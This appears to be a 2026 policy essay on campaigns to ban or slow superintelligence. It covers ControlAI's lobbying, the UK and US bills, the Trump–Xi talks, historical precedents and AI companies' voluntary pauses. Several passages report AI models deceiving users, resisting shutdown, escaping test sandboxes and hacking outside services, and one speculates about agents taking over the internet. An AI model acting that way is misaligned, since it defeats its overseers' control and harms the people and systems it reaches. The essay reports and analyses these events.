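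Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Technology companies had far more people, though. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Most of these companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and competition law, so the figure overstates how many worked on AI. She also mentions that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for the 2026 elections to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development, a threat that pressures legislators rather than persuading them.

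The industry lost some of these fights. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, despite objections from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which much of the industry had wanted. Both decisions left existing policy in place, as Frank Baumgartner's research on lobbying would predict, but only the veto favored the companies.

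### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, runs the AI campaign with the best numerical data. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024.

They work through five steps. They first write to a parliamentarian, who has usually never heard of them. If she agrees to meet, they explain the risk, answer her questions and then ask her to sign a short statement. The next step is for her to say something in public, for instance in a newspaper article. Finally, she may ask a minister a question in Parliament, call a debate or propose a change to a bill.

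The statement repeats the 2023 warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. When ControlAI showed a draft to some MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

García Martínez, who gave 140 of the first briefings, found the earliest supporters the hardest to win because they couldn't point to colleagues who had already joined. Once the campaign had about 10 supporters, it grew in step with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. When one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she learned to bring to each meeting something the parliamentarian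 could do.

She gives some of the credit to sexualised deepfakes, which had made AI a live political issue, and to visible improvements in the technology. These developments could also explain some of the faster growth she attributes to critical mass, since they and the growth both came late in the campaign.

lgonza reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three ControlAI staff worked on the campaign full time. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff went on to sign.

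ControlAI's Canadian campaign depends mainly on Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Bengio. Since July 2025 he has briefed over 135 members of the Canadian Parliament, about three in ten. Writing as Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he says that more than 40 now publicly support a statement released in June. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence. This is a bigger demand than the one the British supporters signed.

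Buteau's organisation has also testified before four parliamentary committees. But another group that has lobbied in Canada since 2022 writes in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa", although more and more parliamentarians and officials have heard the case and expressed concern.

### What the conversion rate leaves out

A conversion rate of nearly half sounds like strong evidence that briefings change minds. It could also come about if they changed none. Britain has about 1,400 parliamentarians, counting the devolved legislatures. Suppose 150 of them already worry enough about AI to sign, and half of these accept a meeting. Suppose 80 of the other 1,250 accept one as well, out of curiosity or politeness. If only the worried ones sign, the rate is:

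75 / (75 + 80) ≈ 48%

The truth is unlikely to be that extreme. García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems sometimes deceive their users or resist shutdown even though no engineer programmed them to. People who had never heard of the problem can't all have held a firm view on it. But nobody has published how many parliamentarians ignored ControlAI's emails, or how those who accepted a meeting differed from the rest.

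The figures also suggest that many people signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with people who did not yet support the campaign, a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent would account for only about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. Some parliamentarians signed by email or before their meeting started. lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. The other signatories may have agreed already, or they may have heard the argument from colleagues, in which case the briefings had a wider effect than the conversion rate shows.

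The evaluation has no control group of parliamentarians whom ControlAI did not contact. Signatures would be awkward to compare anyway, since nobody signs ControlAI's statement unless somebody shows it to them, so speeches and votes would be better measures. ControlAI could have randomly chosen which parliamentarians to write to first and then counted who raised the subject in Parliament, much as Hjort and colleagues did with Brazilian mayors.

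### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, without a control group, and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They declare a conflict of interest because they belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on their draft. Their figures for ControlAI come from its own reports and staff, and they recommend that donors give it more money.

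They do publish enough detail for readers to redo the calculations. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors, so neither is much help as a benchmark. The Conservative Environment Network and the development charity Results UK built up their membership over 15 and 40 years, so their yearly averages look tiny. The table shows the other four.

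| Campaign | Aim | Supporters gained per year | Per parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Binding AI regulation | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | A binding climate law | 118 | 6 to 12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, from 2022 | Opposition to net zero policies | 17 | 8 to 33 |

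On these figures, Zero Hour may have been more efficient than ControlAI, depending on whether one or two people did Zero Hour's parliamentary work. ControlAI's speed also depends on which supporters are counted and on the start date. All 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were MPs, while only about 46 of ControlAI's were. ControlAI therefore gained roughly 35 MPs a year, the same rate as Zero Hour. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the evaluation does, and a September start would cut ControlAI's yearly total from 94 supporters to about 75.

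ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, but polls already showed 61 per cent support for a referendum when it began. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and won a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, although the 412 MPs who backed it had only signed a parliamentary motion. Many weak commitments apparently achieved more than fewer strong ones, perhaps because ministers could see how many voters were behind them.

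The strength of the commitment ControlAI asks for is also debatable. The evaluation rates it fairly high because signatories publicly call for specific and somewhat controversial regulation on a technically complex issue. But Labour had already promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep a promise their party had made.

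### Who was meeting the ministers

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies and their allies were meeting ministers. Using disclosure records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry on AI policy, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the science and technology department, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

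Ministers meet companies for many reasons, including investment and plans for data centres, so companies probably didn't use most of those meetings to argue against regulation. The comparison with briefings of MPs is also uneven, according to the evaluation itself, because MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. The records still show who had regular access to ministers. In Britain the government controls most of the Commons' time and usually has a majority there, so a campaign can win over many backbenchers and still fail to change policy without a minister's support.

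### An amendment and a bill in Westminster

In 2026, ControlAI's supporters began to use their positions in Parliament. In a Lords debate on 8 January, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In reply to a question on 26 January, the government said that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

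In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Computer Weekly called it a "kill switch". On 3 June UK Parliament's page on *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* still listed the amendment as not considered. MPs debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

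*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. This suggests that they had not accepted Sobel's amendment, since they would have little reason to explore powers already in the bill. It is also the closest thing to a policy effect in the campaign's record, because ministers were considering a power with a similar purpose less than six months after Sobel proposed his.

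But ministers had other reasons to consider it. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes recent warnings from financial regulators. It also mentions disclosures by AI companies and the AI Security Institute about what models had done unprompted, including one that used deception to reach its objective. A government draft that borrowed Sobel's wording would be evidence of his influence, as the borrowed treaty text was for the American physicists who worked on anti-satellite weapons.

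Sobel asked for much more on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict work leading towards it, and create criminal offences punishable by fines or prison sentences. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that "we need to take back control," presenting the bill as a matter of national security and sovereignty.

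Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May the milder statement had 93 supporters at Westminster. If most of the letter's signatories were among them, the campaign kept a large majority of those supporters when it moved from calling for regulation to calling for a ban.

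The government said the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, and a single MP can often stop one at second reading by objecting after time for debate has run out.

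Burnham had become Britain's prime minister by then, and Sobel noted that AI policy had been "elevated to the Cabinet table". A change of government had helped the campaigns against germ weapons and landmines, but so far it has not been enough for the AI campaign. A British ban would also do little by itself, because American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models. Burnham would give up an industry he hopes to attract in return for a treaty that depends on the American and Chinese governments.

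### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American version, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

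The bill has little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities in both houses. Sanders seems to have had voters in mind as well, telling Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". The 1983 nuclear freeze resolution did not stop any weapons, but it was part of a movement that helped bring forward arms talks.

Critics have focused on the scope of the bill's ban, which covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published on 19 November in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own description. The objection has some force, because AI models already outperform people at many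 intellectual tasks and the law would need to specify how many such tasks would put a system under the ban.

Sobel's bill tries to avoid this by defining superintelligence through its effects. It covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can displace or get around the authorities. That definition would not cover a program that is only very good at mathematics. But a regulator might not be able to tell whether a system has that ability until somebody has built it. The ban on blinding lasers was easier to write because governments could prohibit weapons designed to blind, whereas a company training an AI model may not know what the model will be able to do.

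No vote on the Sanders–Casar bill was expected when Reason attacked it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Trump and Xi

In September 2026 the president was more opposed to AI oversight than several AI companies were, although American inaction on AI is usually attributed to companies lobbying against rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay calling for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Cappelletti reports that President Donald Trump resisted calls for more government oversight, putting him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. In remarks quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), Trump played down the fears and said, "We're leading China in AI."

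Beijing also rejected Amodei's argument, but gave a different reason. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said in response to the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. A Chinese official had little reason to welcome advice from an American company while the US government was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

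Yet later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

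The warnings from scientists and company leaders may not explain the agreement, even though it came soon after them. The warnings called for a slowdown, and neither government agreed to one. An incident channel lets each government ask the other what has gone wrong before assuming an attack, and neither has to give up any AI capability. Both governments could want that without accepting any of the campaigners' claims about extinction. Presidents also like to have something to announce after a summit, and American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in 2024.

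There is hardly any sign that Xi changed his mind. He had already said at a conference in Shanghai before the September summit that AI should "always remain under human control", and the Chinese account in November repeated the idea in almost the same words. Trump moved further, from playing down the danger to accepting that some guardrails were needed. Reporting on the talks covers what the two sides announced but little about who had advised either president, so Trump might have been responding to his officials, the company leaders, recent incidents or Xi himself.

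Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, both governments put it in writing.

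## Persuading the people who build the technology

The head of an AI company can delay a training run without waiting for legislation or an international agreement. Campaigners therefore sometimes appeal to the scientists, engineers and executives who develop a technology. There are few of them, and they rarely need to be told about the danger, since they were often the first to notice it.

Builders are hard to persuade to stop because each expects a rival to carry on. If five laboratories can do the work and each has a 0.8 chance of agreeing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five stop is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another. A laboratory that would gladly stop if the others did may refuse because it doubts they will, so a persuader has to vouch for each laboratory to the others, as Norman Cousins did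 for Kennedy and Khrushchev. A single refusal also does more damage to some requests than to others. If the request is to keep a result secret, one laboratory can defeat it by publishing a paper, but a slowdown can survive the refusal of a company that is years behind.

### Szilard and the fission papers

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to measure the neutrons first, and suggested that physicists might keep such results out of the journals. He promised to cable if his American colleagues agreed on a policy.

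Joliot-Curie heard nothing more for weeks. On 8 March his team sent its results to *Nature*, which printed them ten days later. Szilard, meanwhile, had found the neutrons himself in New York and was trying to persuade his colleagues not to publish. Enrico Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the others, and Patrick Blackett thought that British journals would cooperate. A cable with the proposal reached Paris at the end of March. Joliot-Curie and his two co-workers answered that it was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of similar work. In April they published again, estimating that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, although the true figure is nearer 2.5.

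Szilard was right about the effect of publication. Within days of the April paper, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive, and physicists in Göttingen alerted the education ministry. Joliot-Curie's reasons are harder to judge. He believed in open science, he wanted credit for a discovery that several teams were pursuing, and he had grounds to think someone else would publish anyway. The first two would have been reasons to refuse even if Szilard had cabled in February.

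Szilard had failed to persuade Frédéric Joliot to keep his fission research secret, but the war changed Joliot's mind. In October 1939 his Paris team deposited its work on chain reactions in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. In the spring of 1940 Szilard got Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. That June two Berkeley physicists still published their discovery of the first element heavier than uranium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication, so secrecy no longer depended on Szilard talking to each physicist.

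German scientists later tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Popular accounts attribute the mistake of rejecting graphite to Szilard's secrecy. Some historians are less sure, because German scientists knew that impurities might have caused the result, and the army may have rejected purer graphite because of its cost. The secrecy also drew Soviet attention. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

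### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had more success in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to ones in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object.

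In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including several leaders of the field, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other research in the field could continue, though they urged caution about inserting animal genes.

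The moratorium lasted about seven months, with no known violations. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a graded scheme. The riskier an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The attendees agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned the scheme into binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976, and relaxed them from 1979 as no evidence of harm appeared.

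The scientists had persuaded one another with almost no outside pressure, though some also wanted to head off a law. They gave up little, since seven months is a short delay in basic research and everybody in the field faced the same rule. The signatories were also the people best placed to break it. Compliance slipped once money was at stake. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it, and had to destroy the results and start again. The meeting also left weapons off its agenda, and the secret Soviet programme was taking up genetic engineering in the same years.

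### Gene-edited babies

Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, tried a similar approach forty years later. A new tool, CRISPR, had made it much easier to edit genes, including in embryos, whose descendants would inherit the changes. In March 2015 eighteen scientists and ethicists, among them Berg, Baltimore and CRISPR's co-inventor Jennifer Doudna, strongly discouraged anyone from using it to make gene-edited babies for the time being. That December an international summit in Washington, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called it "irresponsible to proceed" until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed.

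In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He knew about the statements and had discussed the ethics with Western scientists for two years. He cited a 2017 report by the American national academies, which replaced "not yet" with conditions under which a trial might be acceptable. His experiment met few of them, since doctors already had safer ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children.

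Several American scientists had known what He Jiankui was planning. Some told him not to do it, but none warned the public. The norm was strong enough that they disapproved, but it didn't specify anyone they could report him to.

The response was fast and nearly unanimous. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's work within a day or so, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. In March 2019 Berg and seventeen others called for a global moratorium, though Doudna and Baltimore did not sign. A third child was later born from He's experiment, but there is no confirmed case of another scientist producing a gene-edited baby.

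Persuasion had worked on almost everyone before He Jiankui defected in 2018, and his defection did not start a race, though the law may have been the main restraint since then. Rivals had little to gain from copying him because the edits were sloppy, the patients didn't need them and he went to prison. Commercial interest has since revived. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

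### The six-month pause of 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. If the companies did not pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to make them. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed the letter.

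No leading company announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI may have done much of what the letter asked, but there is no sign that the letter was the reason. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and reported in December that the model had beaten GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Anthropic released a new version of its model, Claude, in July. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada two weeks before the letter appeared, and the company released its first model in November.

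Biologists in 1974 knew which experiments to put off and could expect a meeting within months to settle the rules. The AI companies had no agreed way to tell in advance whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and no way to check on competitors. Another objection, from Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He compares aligning the models of those days (making sure they pursue the goals their developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

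### Why Amodei changed his position

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published that essay on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and, as Fortune (2026) reported, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Amodei thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of such agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

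His plan had three steps. First, each frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models) would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly the same day. They did so in social media posts, which did not commit them to anything.

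There is good evidence for Amodei's first reason. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Four days before the essay, Fortune (2026) reported something similar at OpenAI, whose researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

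The companies' own pauses also suggest that events mattered more than campaigns.

| Company and date | What it held back | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic, disclosed by 2 September | Some advanced training | Concern over rogue agents |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's escape from a training sandbox |
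| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

Two of these pauses came before Amodei published his essay. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to reveal one. Both companies had therefore already shown that they would pause when their own systems alarmed them.

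Evidence of persuasion from outside is harder to find. Amodei still rejects the 2023 request, so it did not gradually win him over. Persuasion by colleagues is more plausible. In July 2026 employees of frontier companies had issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and cited the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei based his title on the statement's and linked to it but, as with the Soviet draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons, the borrowing doesn't show what made him want the policy. Senior figures also signed the statement, including Jared Kaplan, one of Amodei's co-founders, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

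Earlier persuasion probably influenced how Amodei understood the Hugging Face incident. He had been working on AI's risks since 2016, and an executive without that background might have treated it as just an expensive security breach. Amodei notes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

### Outside reviewers and a six-week delay

Anthropic began with the step it could take alone. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedding evaluators in AI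 companies. Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a final test could not have caught it. Apollo was itself moving towards embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The first results were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The reviewers could still share their main conclusions freely, and some were unfavorable to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated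 research.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) revealed a delay to Anthropic's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to secure the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic would also try a 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for research on improving later models.

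Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is smaller beside the acceleration that worried him. Suppose the company now moves twice as fast as it did a year ago, and that the delay stops all progress for six weeks of the year, which it won't, since work on existing models continues. Its pace over the year would be:

2 × (46 / 52) ≈ 1.8 times the earlier one

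Outsiders also can't easily tell what the company gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and was moving to the next stage of work as usual. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. A reviewer with METR's access could settle the question by comparing the company's plans from before and after the decision.

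### How to measure a limit

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman's statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

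OpenAI did propose a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. (The average is a geometric one, and the units are really fragments of words.) Researchers usually report the natural logarithm, which they call loss:

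ln 8 ≈ 2.08

A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Publishing them therefore disadvantaged OpenAI slightly, but more than endorsing Amodei's essay did.

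In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve too. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it describes only the raw model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It misses what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Companies could also game it, and a limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

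Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would miss. Among models whose weights anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast at fixed perplexity as the best models improved overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take almost two with a strict cap (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Ivanov isn't sure it does, and companies under a cap would presumably work harder on everything the cap leaves out. A cap like this would slow companies down without stopping them, which is what Amodei says he wants.

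Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking other measures: how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A company would find it harder to make all of these look better at once, but outsiders could not check any of them without access to the company's systems.

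### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now known. They argue that the executives' public agreement on 12 September amounted to an illegal deal between competitors that would leave subscribers with a worse product. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The complaint also cites the employees' July statement as evidence of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

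Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering conversations about safety. Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one. Trump opposed new oversight, so a waiver looked unlikely that autumn.

Whatever the court decides, the suit targets the most important step, which is agreement between rivals. Builders hesitate to stop because they doubt their rivals will stop too, and the usual remedy is to negotiate an agreement with them. Berg and his colleagues could do that openly in 1974 because they weren't selling anything. If companies can safely act only alone, they still face the problem their own employees described in July. Pachocki's proposal may be a way around this. As Kaplan describes it, each company would individually adopt common limits and publish its measurements, so the others could see what it was doing without signing anything. It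 isn't known whether Pachocki designed the proposal with the lawsuit in mind.

### The case against the companies

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to stop if they wanted to. In a post that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes with approval, he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and argued that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He also argued that, after the Hugging Face incident, giving up some raw power for reliability was simply good business.

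This may well be true, and it would make Amodei's restraint less admirable but no less useful. It doesn't, however, explain the request for coordination, because a company that wanted only to reassure customers could have stayed quiet about that and avoided a lawsuit. A company that was ahead might like a rule that kept its rivals behind it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes that case from the left. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, that each proposal would benefit it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

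Karpf mainly objects to companies policing themselves. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the law requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He expects that evaluators who have a desk at Anthropic but earn a fraction of an employee's salary will eventually apply for a job there. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR's first reports support both sides a little. Karpf would predict the redactions, but a captured auditor would be unlikely to have announced them or to have questioned whether the company had passed its own warning threshold.

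The Free Beacon's editors also argue that pacing would hand America's lead to China. Amodei responds that the United States should slow down only within that lead and protect it with export controls on chips. By his own account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, which leaves little time for slowing down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasts, agrees that the lead is short but thinks that making superintelligence safe will need many years of slower progress. Since no American lead is that long, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with Beijing.

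The two objections rest on different guesses about how long alignment will take. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the American lead might provide much of that time. If Lifland is right, restraint by American companies can only be an opening offer, and its value depends on whether China's leaders reciprocate, which they had not yet done in Xi's talks with Trump.

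### Did the warnings start the race?

Because Szilard feared a German bomb, he and Einstein sent Roosevelt a letter that helped start the American bomb program. Some critics think people who warned about superintelligence likewise inspired the AI companies now trying to build it.

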